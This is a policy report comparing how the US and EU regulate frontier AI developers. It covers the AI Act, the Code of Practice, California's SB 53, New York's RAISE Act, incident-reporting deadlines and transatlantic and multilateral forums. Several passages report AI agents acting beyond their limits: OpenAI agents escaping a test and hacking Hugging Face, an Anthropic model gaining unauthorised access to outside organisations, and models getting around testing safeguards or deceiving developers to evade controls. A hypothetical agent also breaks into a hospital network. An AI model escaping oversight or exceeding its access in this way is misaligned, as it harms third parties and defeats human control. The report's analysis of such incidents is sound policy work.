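The AI Act offers a partial test. On 25 April 2025, the US Mission to the EU urged the Commission to discard the draft Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act's duties for general-purpose models. According to RANE (2025), a risk consultancy, the Mission also asked the EU to pause the whole Act until it had addressed American concerns. The Commission published the Code that July anyway, and an American-based industry group complained that it was still disproportionate.

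The EU did soften other parts of the Act. On 7 May 2026 negotiators agreed on the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that loosened the Act's rules for industrial AI. BISI's *AI Omnibus Implementation Rollbacks* attributes the change to pressure from member states led by Germany and France, which worried about their own manufacturers. American pressure may have helped, but European governments had enough reasons of their own. Together with the September questionnaires, this record suggests that open American pressure has not stopped the EU from regulating frontier developers, though it cannot show what the Commission decided not to propose.

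A dispute over supply chains comes closer to what TTIP's critics predicted. In the Turnberry deal, the EU pledged that its laws on companies' responsibility for environmental and social harm in their supply chains would not hamper transatlantic trade. In August 2026 the US cited that pledge when it urged the EU to ease the laws, according to CNA's *US raises pressure on EU to 'deliver' on non-tariff trade commitments* (2026). Euronews' *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc* (2026) reported that the EU had already narrowed the laws under pressure from businesses, but the US said this did not go far enough. The US was using a vague promise, made a year earlier in a trade deal, to press for changes to legislation, and it could use a similar promise about AI testing in the same way.

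Most of this pressure, however, came through letters, tariff threats and visa bans after the Trade and Technology Council had stopped meeting, so keeping AI out of a forum does not protect the EU from such pressure. A forum with published agendas might even make the pressure easier to see, if parliaments and outside groups could follow its work.

### What the two camps agree on

Both camps expect a trade forum to treat a safety rule mainly as a cost. The National Trade Estimate is a good example, because USTR compiles it to find obstacles to exports and has no reason to record the accidents that a foreign law prevents. Public Citizen's *Comments to USTR on the National Trade Estimate Report* calls the result a "value judgment" about what American policy should favour. The Trump administration would not describe it that way, but it uses the list as a guide to what foreign governments should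 change. Exporters bring trade officials complaints and figures, but nobody reports to them the disasters that a rule has prevented.

This tendency has exceptions. The revived annex on medicine factories is part of a trade agreement, yet it left regulators free to inspect any factory themselves. The two camps also accept some of the same kinds of cooperation. The Carolina Principles support voluntary international cooperation and results-focused standards, including international standards, and the European Parliament wants regulators to work together on AI safety. Shared test methods would fit both texts, since each government would still decide how much risk to accept. Equivalence and harmonisation are much harder to reconcile with either camp's position because they limit that choice.

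## The case for technical and multilateral bodies instead

The Trump administration, the European Parliament and supporters of a trade forum could probably all accept shared test methods. Some governments and researchers want much more coordination, but doubt that trade ministers in Washington and Brussels are the right people to organise it. They would rather rely on the scientists who test models, standards organisations, or a new international institution. Most of these bodies would also include countries outside the US and the EU.

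### Why not a bilateral trade forum?

The result of a frontier model test depends on details that ministers never see. Suppose a model can break into a practice computer system on one attempt in five. An institute that allows a single attempt has a 20% chance of recording a success, while one that allows ten independent attempts has an 89% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰). One government might then conclude that the model is fairly safe and the other that it is dangerous, even though both institutes reported honestly. Evaluators can run both versions of the test and work out which is closer to what a real attacker would do. Negotiators might compromise on five attempts, which has no scientific basis. Supporters of a trade forum can reply that ministers would only commission the work and set deadlines, leaving the protocol to experts.

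The second reason is that AI incidents often affect more than two jurisdictions. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, cites the case of rogue OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face, a website where developers around the world share models. She expects such incidents to recur, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. A warning system between Washington and Brussels would not reach Ottawa, Tokyo or Nairobi. Ten governments would need 45 bilateral channels to warn one another directly, but only one shared channel. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, argues more generally that governments may be unable to keep their citizens safe without cooperating, because the most severe risks can cross borders.

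Other countries also have much of what frontier AI depends on. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and South Korea makes most of the fast memory used with them. Britain is home to Google DeepMind and to one of the largest government teams testing frontier models. Canada is putting $150 million into the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI. China produces more leading models than any country except the US.

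A deal between the US and the EU would be enough to spare American developers from repeating the same test in Europe. It would not be enough to contain a dangerous model that anyone can download, because it leaves out too many of the places where someone could build or misuse one.

### The network of government testing institutes

The closest thing to a technical alternative is the group of AI safety institutes that grew out of a series of AI summits. In November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the US and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England promising to work together on AI risks, according to Dawn's *UK, US, China sign safety pledge at AI summit*. Britain and the US then set up AI safety institutes, and other governments followed. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, South Korea's science minister promised to strengthen cooperation among the institutes,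 according to a UK government press release.

The institutes formed a network in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China, which had signed at Bletchley, was not among them. The AI Office represents the EU, so the network brings it together with CAISI without a trade forum. However, the TTC's chairs had announced a direct dialogue between the two bodies some months before the network was formed.

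The network has no treaty behind it and no power over developers. Its main practical work is joint testing, in which several institutes run the same evaluation and compare how they did it:

- In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a trial run on Meta's Llama 3.1 model. They tested its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to make things up when summarising a text.
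- In early 2025, members tested two freely downloadable models in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about matters such as violent crime and privacy. The models' safeguards held up better in some languages than in others. AI graders and human graders also disagreed about some of the answers.
- In July 2025, members published a third exercise, on AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks. Because agent testing was so new, the participants concentrated on problems of method rather than on the models' scores.

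The language exercise is a good argument for wide membership. A criminal with translation software can exploit a weak safeguard in any language, and a purely transatlantic project would probably not have included Kiswahili or Malay. All three exercises were limited to shared methods, however. None obliged a government to accept another's results or changed what a developer has to do, so they do not yet count as successes by the standard used for trade forums.

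Politics has also affected the network. The US helped to lead the first exercise but was not among the participants named in the third. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, six months after the American institute made a similar change to its name. Work continued through both changes, which is some evidence that a group of ten can keep working when one member loses interest.

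### Voluntary codes and technical standards

In October 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 group of rich democracies produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through its Hiroshima process. The code lists eleven actions, including testing a model before release, watching for misuse afterwards, sharing information about incidents and protecting the model's weights. The US and the EU both endorsed it, so they already have a common text on what a careful developer should do.

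In February 2025 the OECD added a reporting framework. A company fills in a long questionnaire about how it applies the code, and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several Japanese firms. Any government can read the same report, which makes it easier to find out what a developer does. But the companies describe their own practices and the OECD does not check their answers, so a regulator could not safely treat a report as proof of compliance.

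There is some demand for this kind of common reference. The Norwegian government's *Expectations for the Hiroshima AI Process*, a speech on AI and fraud, accepts that companies have a genuine concern about fragmented national requirements. It also says that Norway cannot deal with AI-enabled fraud alone.

Standards bodies write more detailed texts. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have run a joint committee on AI since 2017. National standards bodies send experts, and each participating country has one vote. The American National Standards Institute provides the secretariat, so the US is closely involved. The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, appeared in December 2023. An auditor can use it to check whether a company has a working system for finding and managing AI risks, but it sets no limit on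 how much help an AI model may give a user with a pathogen.

CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, write standards for the AI Act at the Commission's request. If the Commission approves a standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a company following it complies with the matching part of the law. Long-standing agreements allow the European bodies to adopt ISO and IEC texts as their own. American engineers could therefore help write an international standard that later counts as evidence of compliance in Europe, without any negotiation between trade ministers.

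This is the most direct way for a technical committee's work to gain legal effect, but it currently suits frontier AI poorly. The European committee has worked mainly on high-risk uses such as hiring, not on frontier models, and it missed its original deadline of April 2025. An ISO standard often takes about three years, during which developers release several generations of models. Company experts also help write the standards, which raises the worry about corporate influence that campaigners had about TTIP.

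### Proposals for a new institution

Calls for stronger arrangements multiplied in 2026. In June a scientific panel set up by the United Nations warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm". In July the UN held a conference in Geneva that the EU's representative described as the first meeting of all UN member states dedicated to AI governance (European Union, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026).

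On 21 September, leaders and ministers of 20 countries, and von der Leyen for the Commission, issued a joint statement, reproduced in full in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They wrote that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They asked companies for safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and said governments should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model's capabilities cross a threshold.

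A 21st country had joined the call by the next day. But Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed. Nearly all the leading developers are based in those six countries. The call's wording is also softer than the headlines suggested. The leaders asked for mandatory testing without saying who would require it, and asked the UN only to explore creating an institution.

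Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney spoke to other leaders about a more specific idea, a "technology stability" board to regulate AI, according to the Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026). The name echoes the Financial Stability Board, which Carney used to chair. Its current chair warned the G20 about frontier AI in August 2026. The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) reported that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed an AI safety organisation with his G7 counterparts in September. In an open letter to EU leaders, several safety groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asked the EU to back the board.

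The proposal is hard to judge yet because the board's membership and powers remain unclear. Governments could easily join a board that compared national rules and published its findings, but they could also easily ignore it. A board that could halt a release would need powers that no large government has offered to give up. On 3 December 2026, Solomon was still telling reporters that something had to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

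French President Emmanuel Macron got some of the absentees to sign a different text. The signatories of the Paris Declaration of 9 November promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a public repository of test methods and results, and faster warnings about serious incidents. They also recognise a role for the network of testing institutes in making results easier to compare. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, including France, Japan and the UK, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Commission is not on the list, although von der Leyen had signed the September statement.

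Two further efforts depend on politics in 2027. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the UK's coming G20 presidency. The EU renewed its push for a global pact after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the US midterm elections in November. Virkkunen said Brussels was working through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Von der Leyen saw an opening to discuss global AI governance with Congress, but said it would take time. Her caution seems right, since Congress can pass laws and hold hearings but cannot make President Trump sign a pact.

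### Enforcement and American participation

None of these bodies can fine a developer or stop a release. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Declaration lacks enforcement power. The signatories agreed no shared limits on risk. They committed to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so the promise is only as strong as the national rules behind it.

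The TTC could not fine anyone either. Enforcement has to come from domestic law in both cases, so the choice between them should depend on which body produces something domestic regulators can use. The open letter to EU leaders takes this view, calling for the EU to enforce the AI Act fully and build its own capacity to check developers' claims, and for an international board as well.

A harder objection to answer is that the US can turn down a multilateral body as easily as a bilateral forum. The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) reported that while 20 governments were asking for stronger oversight in September, the US was rejecting any push to regulate AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris discussions, but the US did not sign the statement. Washington may prefer a bilateral channel run by economic officials. Euronews' *US and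 China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026) reported that American and Chinese economic officials discussed a way to communicate about AI concerns just before the September statement. Those talks are awkward both for people who think economic officials are the wrong choice for this work and for Europeans who hoped to be the other party.

Supporters of multilateral bodies can reply that if the US walks out of a bilateral forum, nothing is left, whereas the other members of a larger group can keep working and let it return later. Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reports that in September von der Leyen promised closer safety cooperation with Canada, the UK and other like-minded countries, which does not require American consent. Companies can also join without their government, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did in Paris. But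 Google and Meta did not sign, and a company that signs voluntarily can stop cooperating when a test becomes inconvenient. Without Washington, a multilateral body can improve the science of testing and spread warnings, but it has little power over the developers who matter most.

### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement between the camps comes down to five questions of fact or prediction:

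- Are American and European requirements comparable? If the US asks for much less, the EU has little to recognise, whichever body does the negotiating.
- Do trade forums deliver? Supporters point to medicine inspections, and sceptics to electrical safety and TTIP. The TTC's own work on AI is more direct evidence.
- Would an agreement survive courts and elections? A developer will not redesign its testing around a deal that a judge may strike down or the next president may abandon.
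- Will the market align developers anyway? If they apply the EU's rules worldwide to save money, a forum adds little. If they hold models back from Europe or build separate safeguards for it, governments have more reason to coordinate.
- Who can commit each side? Trade officials can promise only what the holders of legal power will carry out, and in the US that power is divided among the president, Congress, federal agencies, the courts and the states.

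## How far US and EU requirements for frontier developers differ

Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission told the news site Axios in September 2026 that the differences between EU and US requirements "are not so big when we look at it in practice," as Stan reported. She said Europe regulates in advance, while Americans often get similar protection through court cases and hundreds of state rules. Meta's August settlement with 51 attorneys general, which limits teenagers' time on Instagram and Facebook, fits her description. But it doesn't cover how frontier developers should test models for biological misuse, so the laws written for those developers are a better way to judge her claim.

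### What the laws contain

Articles 51 to 55 of the AI Act cover general-purpose models. Article 51 presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate models below this threshold based on their capabilities. Under Article 52, a developer has two weeks to notify the Commission that a model has met the threshold or will meet it, and may argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. Article 53 covers technical documentation and copyright for general-purpose models, whether or not they pose systemic risk. Article 54 covers the EU representatives of foreign developers.

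Article 55 contains the safety duties. The developer of a systemic-risk model must evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks it poses. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

These duties bind every such developer, but the Act describes them in a few lines. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice adds the detail in ten commitments. A company that signs agrees to write a safety framework and to study at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It decides beforehand how much risk is acceptable, and it sends the AI Office a report on each model, normally before release. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*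 (2026) explains that a signatory must also assign four responsibilities within the company (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and give the people who hold them enough money, staff, information and computing power. A developer that does not sign must show the AI Office another adequate way to meet Article 55.

California's law, SB 53, differs in how much detail it leaves to developers. According to the full text in AGORA's database entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. If the developer of such a model has over $500 million in annual revenue, it must write, publish and follow a framework for managing "catastrophic risk", defined as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must describe the company's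 approach to ten topics, but the company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. Because the state can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, cautious companies might promise little.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally more ambitious. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained in a memorandum of broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the amended version closely tracks California's law, with a few important differences. One is a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules,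 so New York's requirements may become more detailed without a new statute. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes.

| Duty | AI Act (binding) | Code of Practice (voluntary) | California, SB 53 (binding) | New York, RAISE Act as amended (binding from 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models above 10²⁵ operations, plus others the Commission designates | Developers that sign | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Similar to California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
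| Safety framework | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Written framework covering at least four named dangers, shared with the AI Office | Publish and follow a framework of the company's own design | Similar to California |
| Evaluations | State-of-the-art tests, including adversarial ones | Detailed methods and a report to the AI Office on each model | Assess catastrophic risks and publish a summary | Similar to California |
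| Outside assessment | No general duty, but the Commission can evaluate a model itself | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Describe the approach and disclose outsiders' role | No audit duty |
| Security | "Adequate" protection for the model and its infrastructure | Defences against outside attackers and insiders | Describe and follow practices for protecting unreleased weights | Similar to California |
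| Incident deadline | "Without undue delay" | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | The EU's general whistleblower law applies | No retaliation; yearly reminder of the company's policy | Protection for staff who handle safety risks; anonymous channel at large developers | None in the act |
| Penalties | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None of its own | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
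| Power to restrict a model | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it | None | None | None |

Virkkunen's claim is most accurate for paperwork. A developer that follows the Code will already have most of what California requires in a framework, and can publish a version of it there. Complying with SB 53 does less to prepare a developer for the Code, because a company could satisfy SB 53 without mentioning harmful manipulation in its framework or using an outside evaluator, and could set its risk thresholds wherever it likes.

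The sanctions differ much more. For a developer with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, the maximum EU fine is €300 million. California's attorney general would have to prove around 300 separate violations to reach a similar sum. Only the Commission can take a model off the market under a law that sets out the developer's duties in advance. The US government forced Anthropic to block access to its newest models in June 2026, but it used national security powers, which don't set out requirements for developers to meet.

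California's SB 53 is stricter than the EU's rules on some points. It requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of models they use only internally and to send a summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. It also gives employees who work on safety risks the right to report concerns to the attorney general or a federal authority. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group it protects, and other staff have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Still, SB 53 probably protects an engineer in San Francisco better than the EU's whistleblower rules do, since member states enforce those through their own national law.

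### Two models and two thresholds

Suppose a developer with revenue of $2 billion sells two models in Europe, California and New York, one trained with 6×10²⁵ operations and the other with 3×10²⁶. Both exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, so Article 55 applies to both. Only the larger model exceeds California's threshold of 10²⁶, which brings it under SB 53 and, from January, the RAISE Act. The developer can release the smaller one in either state without publishing a risk assessment.

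Extra training could bring the smaller model under SB 53, which counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. Another 5×10²⁵ operations of either would take it to 1.1×10²⁶, above the law's threshold. If the developer earned $400 million, it would still have to give California a short transparency report on the larger model and notice of any critical safety incident, but would not need a framework. Its EU duties would not change. Even without extra training, because the company has also trained a model above the threshold, SB 53 lets its safety staff report catastrophic dangers from any of its foundation models, including the smaller one.

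The smaller model is a realistic case. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, this count includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic cannot have left out the later training that California counts. A reply to the post suggests that the strongest Claude models were probably above 10²⁶.

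The EU's duties therefore cover many models from one of the leading American developers that California's do not. Companies usually keep their training compute secret, so it is hard to tell how common this is elsewhere. The gap may also widen. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributes many recent gains to better algorithms rather than more computation, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. If that continues, developers will build more dangerous models without reaching 10²⁶ FLOPs.

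A developer that must write a framework for one model may choose to apply it to all its models, so the practical difference could be smaller than the legal one. The legal difference may also not last. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June, although McCandlish expects that threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must consider thresholds in international standards and federal law, but the legislature would have to make any change. If the legislature chose 10²⁵, the largest gap in coverage would close without transatlantic negotiation. The Commission could also close the gap by changing the EU's threshold, which it can do without a new law.

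### One incident, six deadlines

Now suppose that in March 2027 a customer's agent, running on the larger model, ignores its instructions and breaks into a hospital network. It locks staff out of patient records. One patient suffers a serious injury because treatment comes late, and others are still in danger. The developer, which has signed the Code, learns of all this at 9 am on Monday 1 March. Its deadlines are:

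- **Tuesday 2 March, 9 am.** California's 24-hour limit for warning the police or another suitable authority of an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- **Wednesday 3 March.** The Code's two-day limit, if the attack has caused serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure.
- **Thursday 4 March, 9 am.** New York's 72-hour limit.
- **Saturday 6 March.** The Code's five-day limit for a serious cybersecurity breach.
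- **Thursday 11 March.** The Code's ten-day limit, if the model's actions have led to a death.
- **Tuesday 16 March.** California's 15-day limit for reporting to the Office of Emergency Services, and the Code's limit for serious harm to someone's health.

The Code then calls for updates at least every four weeks until the developer resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. California allows a developer to amend its report but does not require amendments.

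A competent company could easily meet all these deadlines by phoning the authorities on Monday, writing one careful report by Wednesday and adapting it for each office. The differing definitions of an incident are a bigger problem. If the agent had copied patient records without hurting anyone, the Code's five-day limit would probably still apply. In California the developer would probably have nothing to report, because most of SB 53's categories require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception. Pozza, Scott and White write in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that New York's amended act borrows some of California's key definitions. Its shorter deadline may therefore not produce many more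 reports.

The Hugging Face hack of July 2026, which followed the escape of OpenAI's agents from an internal cybersecurity test, exposed a difference between EU and US requirements. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) recounts that OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the incident. California's SB 53 did not cover it. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law as a state senator, considers that a mistake. McCandlish blames the law's training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. But the law might not have covered the incident even with a lower threshold, since nobody died or was injured and the developer had set up the test itself. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but by late August it was asking California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to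 strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

The EU's incident-reporting rules also have gaps. OpenAI filed no formal report on a later incident involving RubyGems, a service for sharing software packages, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* also reports that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it. Herbosch and Bastians argue that the Hugging Face incident met the standard but that future ones may not. A shared definition of a reportable incident would therefore help the US and EU more than a shared reporting deadline.

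### How the EU has enforced its rules

The Commission could not punish anyone for ignoring the duties until 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. It can now demand information, evaluate a model, restrict access to it and impose fines, including for refusing an information request (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

A few weeks earlier, the EU had adopted the AI Omnibus. It exempted machinery from direct application of the Act, delayed the deadline for national test schemes and banned AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. It also clarified when the AI Office, rather than a national authority, supervises a product that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) lists no change to the duties in Articles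 51 to 55, so frontier developers, unlike manufacturers, seem to have gained nothing from the law.

The AI Office then sent requests for information to more than 30 providers. Press reports date them to 1 September, but Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first to 24 August. The earlier date is probably right, because Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* also described the first use of the new powers in August. All the providers had to answer questions about their compliance, and those with systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

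OpenAI and Anthropic faced closer scrutiny. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations that summer, around the time of the Hugging Face incident. According to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen said in October that the AI Office was asking about security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. Uuk reports that by November the Commission also wanted the two companies to say how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what each company had changed. It asked, too, about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

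Some of this may fall outside the Act, because Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers told Euronews that this exemption covers the companies' testing. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the case as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape. The exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could plausibly argue that a model that breaks into another company's servers is no longer confined to a laboratory. No court has settled the question. California's duties on internal use are clearer, at least for models above its threshold.

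The EU also depends heavily on what companies choose to tell it. The open letter to EU leaders criticized the most demanding duties for resting on developers' own declarations. Enforcement began four months ago and has consisted mainly of correspondence. This partly supports Virkkunen's phrase "in practice", since developers on both sides of the Atlantic still spend most of their effort describing their own safety work. However, the AI Office can ask follow-up questions and punish a refusal to answer, whereas SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no such power.

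### Does philosophy explain the gaps?

*The Reality of Precaution* (2011), by Jonathan Wiener and colleagues, tests the common explanation that Europeans are cautious about new technology and Americans are not. It combines detailed case studies of other risks, such as genetically modified food, nuclear power and terrorism, with a statistical comparison. The researchers listed almost 3,000 risks to health, safety and the environment, picked 100 at random, and judged whether Europe or the US regulated each one more strictly in every year from 1970 to 2004. The random sample matters because writers on this subject tend to pick famous disputes in which Europe was stricter, such as the one over hormones in beef.

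They found no significant average difference in precaution between Europe and the US over the period. There was some evidence of a modest shift towards greater European precaution after about 1990, but the most common pattern was no change in which side was stricter. Europe was stricter on some risks, such as genetically modified crops, and the US on others, such as fine particles in the air and the spread of mad cow disease through donated blood. The data stop in 2004 and don't cover AI, so they cannot rule out that Europeans are more cautious about this technology, but they make a general difference in temperament an unlikely explanation.

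Many state legislators wanted rules much closer to Europe's but lost parts of them because governors objected. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The state's later law, SB 53, is weaker but still regulates in advance, since it requires safety frameworks and risk assessments before anyone has come to harm. In New York, the final negotiations removed audits and whistleblower protections and reduced the fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

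The thresholds also arose fairly accidentally, rather than from a theory of precaution. California's figure of 10²⁶ operations matches the one in President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked. EU negotiators settled on 10²⁵ about six weeks after that order.

Philosophy helps explain why the Trump administration resists new federal rules and why Americans leave more to the courts, but political bargaining explains more about the state laws. This could be encouraging for a trade forum, because a bargain is easier to revise than a national outlook, and both OpenAI and Anthropic now want California to go further. However, the next governor or legislature could change the terms again.

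### What each side could accept today

For the US or EU to accept compliance work done for the other, both need a similar duty and an official with the power to accept that work. Safety frameworks come close to meeting these conditions. A developer can write one framework to the Code's standard and publish a redacted version in California, which lets companies remove trade secrets and security details if they justify the redactions. The AI Office could also use a framework written for California as evidence, but it would have to ask for whatever SB 53 leaves out, such as the analysis of manipulation.

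Evaluation data are also suitable for coordination. Neither Article 55 nor SB 53 prescribes a particular test for biological misuse, so a developer can use the same results in its model report to the AI Office and its public summary in California. The AI Office could accept such data from CAISI but not from California, because SB 53 does not set up a state body to test models or check a company's results, and the public summary is the developer's own account.

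State laws complicate transatlantic coordination on incident reports. SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own reporting rules, if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. New York's new office can also approve federal alternatives, according to the law firm Davis Polk. California's clause does not mention foreign law, so a report to EU authorities cannot replace one to California. The bodies to which California may forward a report include the federal government and state agencies but no foreign authority.

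In a trade forum, the Commission and the Commerce Department could work around this by agreeing on a common definition of an incident, a common form and a deadline. Commerce could then publish them as guidance, which requires no act of Congress, and California could designate the guidance as equivalent if it was strict enough. The AI Office could accept the same form under Article 55. A developer would then write one report for several authorities, each of which could still respond as it saw fit. This would meet the standard for success, because governments would have changed what they accept from developers. But it would need a federal administration willing to issue the guidance and state officials willing to accept it.

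Other duties are not ready for mutual recognition. The Code expects independent evaluators in most cases, while California only requires a company to disclose whether it used any. An American developer that used none would have no outside assessment for the AI Office to accept. The Code also describes the attackers a company's security should be able to resist, whereas SB 53 leaves the level of protection to the company. Differences in coverage alone rule out treating whole laws as equivalent, since the Commission could hardly accept SB 53 as a substitute for Article 55 for a model that SB 53 does not regulate. And if the Commission ordered a model off the European market, neither California's law nor New York's would give state officials the power to do the same.

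## What transatlantic forums have done on AI, 2021 to 2026

The TTC met while the EU was writing the AI Act and both governments were setting up bodies to examine frontier models. Its chairs put those bodies in touch and produced a roadmap, a glossary and a research programme, but none of their agreements changed what developers have to do. Since 2025 the two sides have dealt with AI mainly through a tariff deal and an American-led supply-chain partnership, neither of which sets safety requirements for models.

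### The TTC's AI projects

The TTC divided its work among ten groups and assigned AI to the group on technology standards. An early product, a study of how AI affects workers, appeared in December 2022 and included case studies of hiring and warehouses.

The Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI and Risk Management came out the same month and was more ambitious. It set out plans for common terms, joint work on international standards, a shared collection of methods for measuring whether an AI system is trustworthy, and a way to track new risks. The roadmap is dated 1 December, the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it was almost certainly written without today's frontier models in mind. In May 2023 the chairs added generative AI to the plan and set up three expert groups to carry it out.

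The roadmap aimed at the second degree of coordination, shared terms and test methods. A common protocol for the pathogen evaluation would have fitted it well, but the experts never published one. At their last meeting, in Leuven, Belgium, in April 2024, the chairs were still talking about "making progress with the implementation", according to the White House text of their joint statement. They called the roadmap essential for minimising divergence between the two systems "as appropriate", which let each government decide how much divergence to accept.

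The experts did finish the glossary. The first edition, in May 2023, defined 65 terms, and the chairs published an update in Leuven after consulting outside groups. The glossary helps engineers and officials read each other's documents, but it has no legal force, and the AI Act has its own definitions. The Act's definition of an AI system closely follows one that OECD members had agreed, so the shared definition that matters most in law came from a different organisation.

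The code of conduct moved from the TTC to the G7 almost as soon as it was announced. Margrethe Vestager, then one of the TTC's two chairs from the Commission, said in May 2023 that a draft of a voluntary code for AI companies would be ready within weeks. The G7 published its Hiroshima code that October, and in Leuven the TTC's chairs encouraged developers to apply it. The TTC's contribution is hard to judge because G7 leaders had launched the Hiroshima process about ten days before Vestager spoke. If it did help, it did so mostly by passing the work to the G7, which also includes Japan, Britain and Canada.

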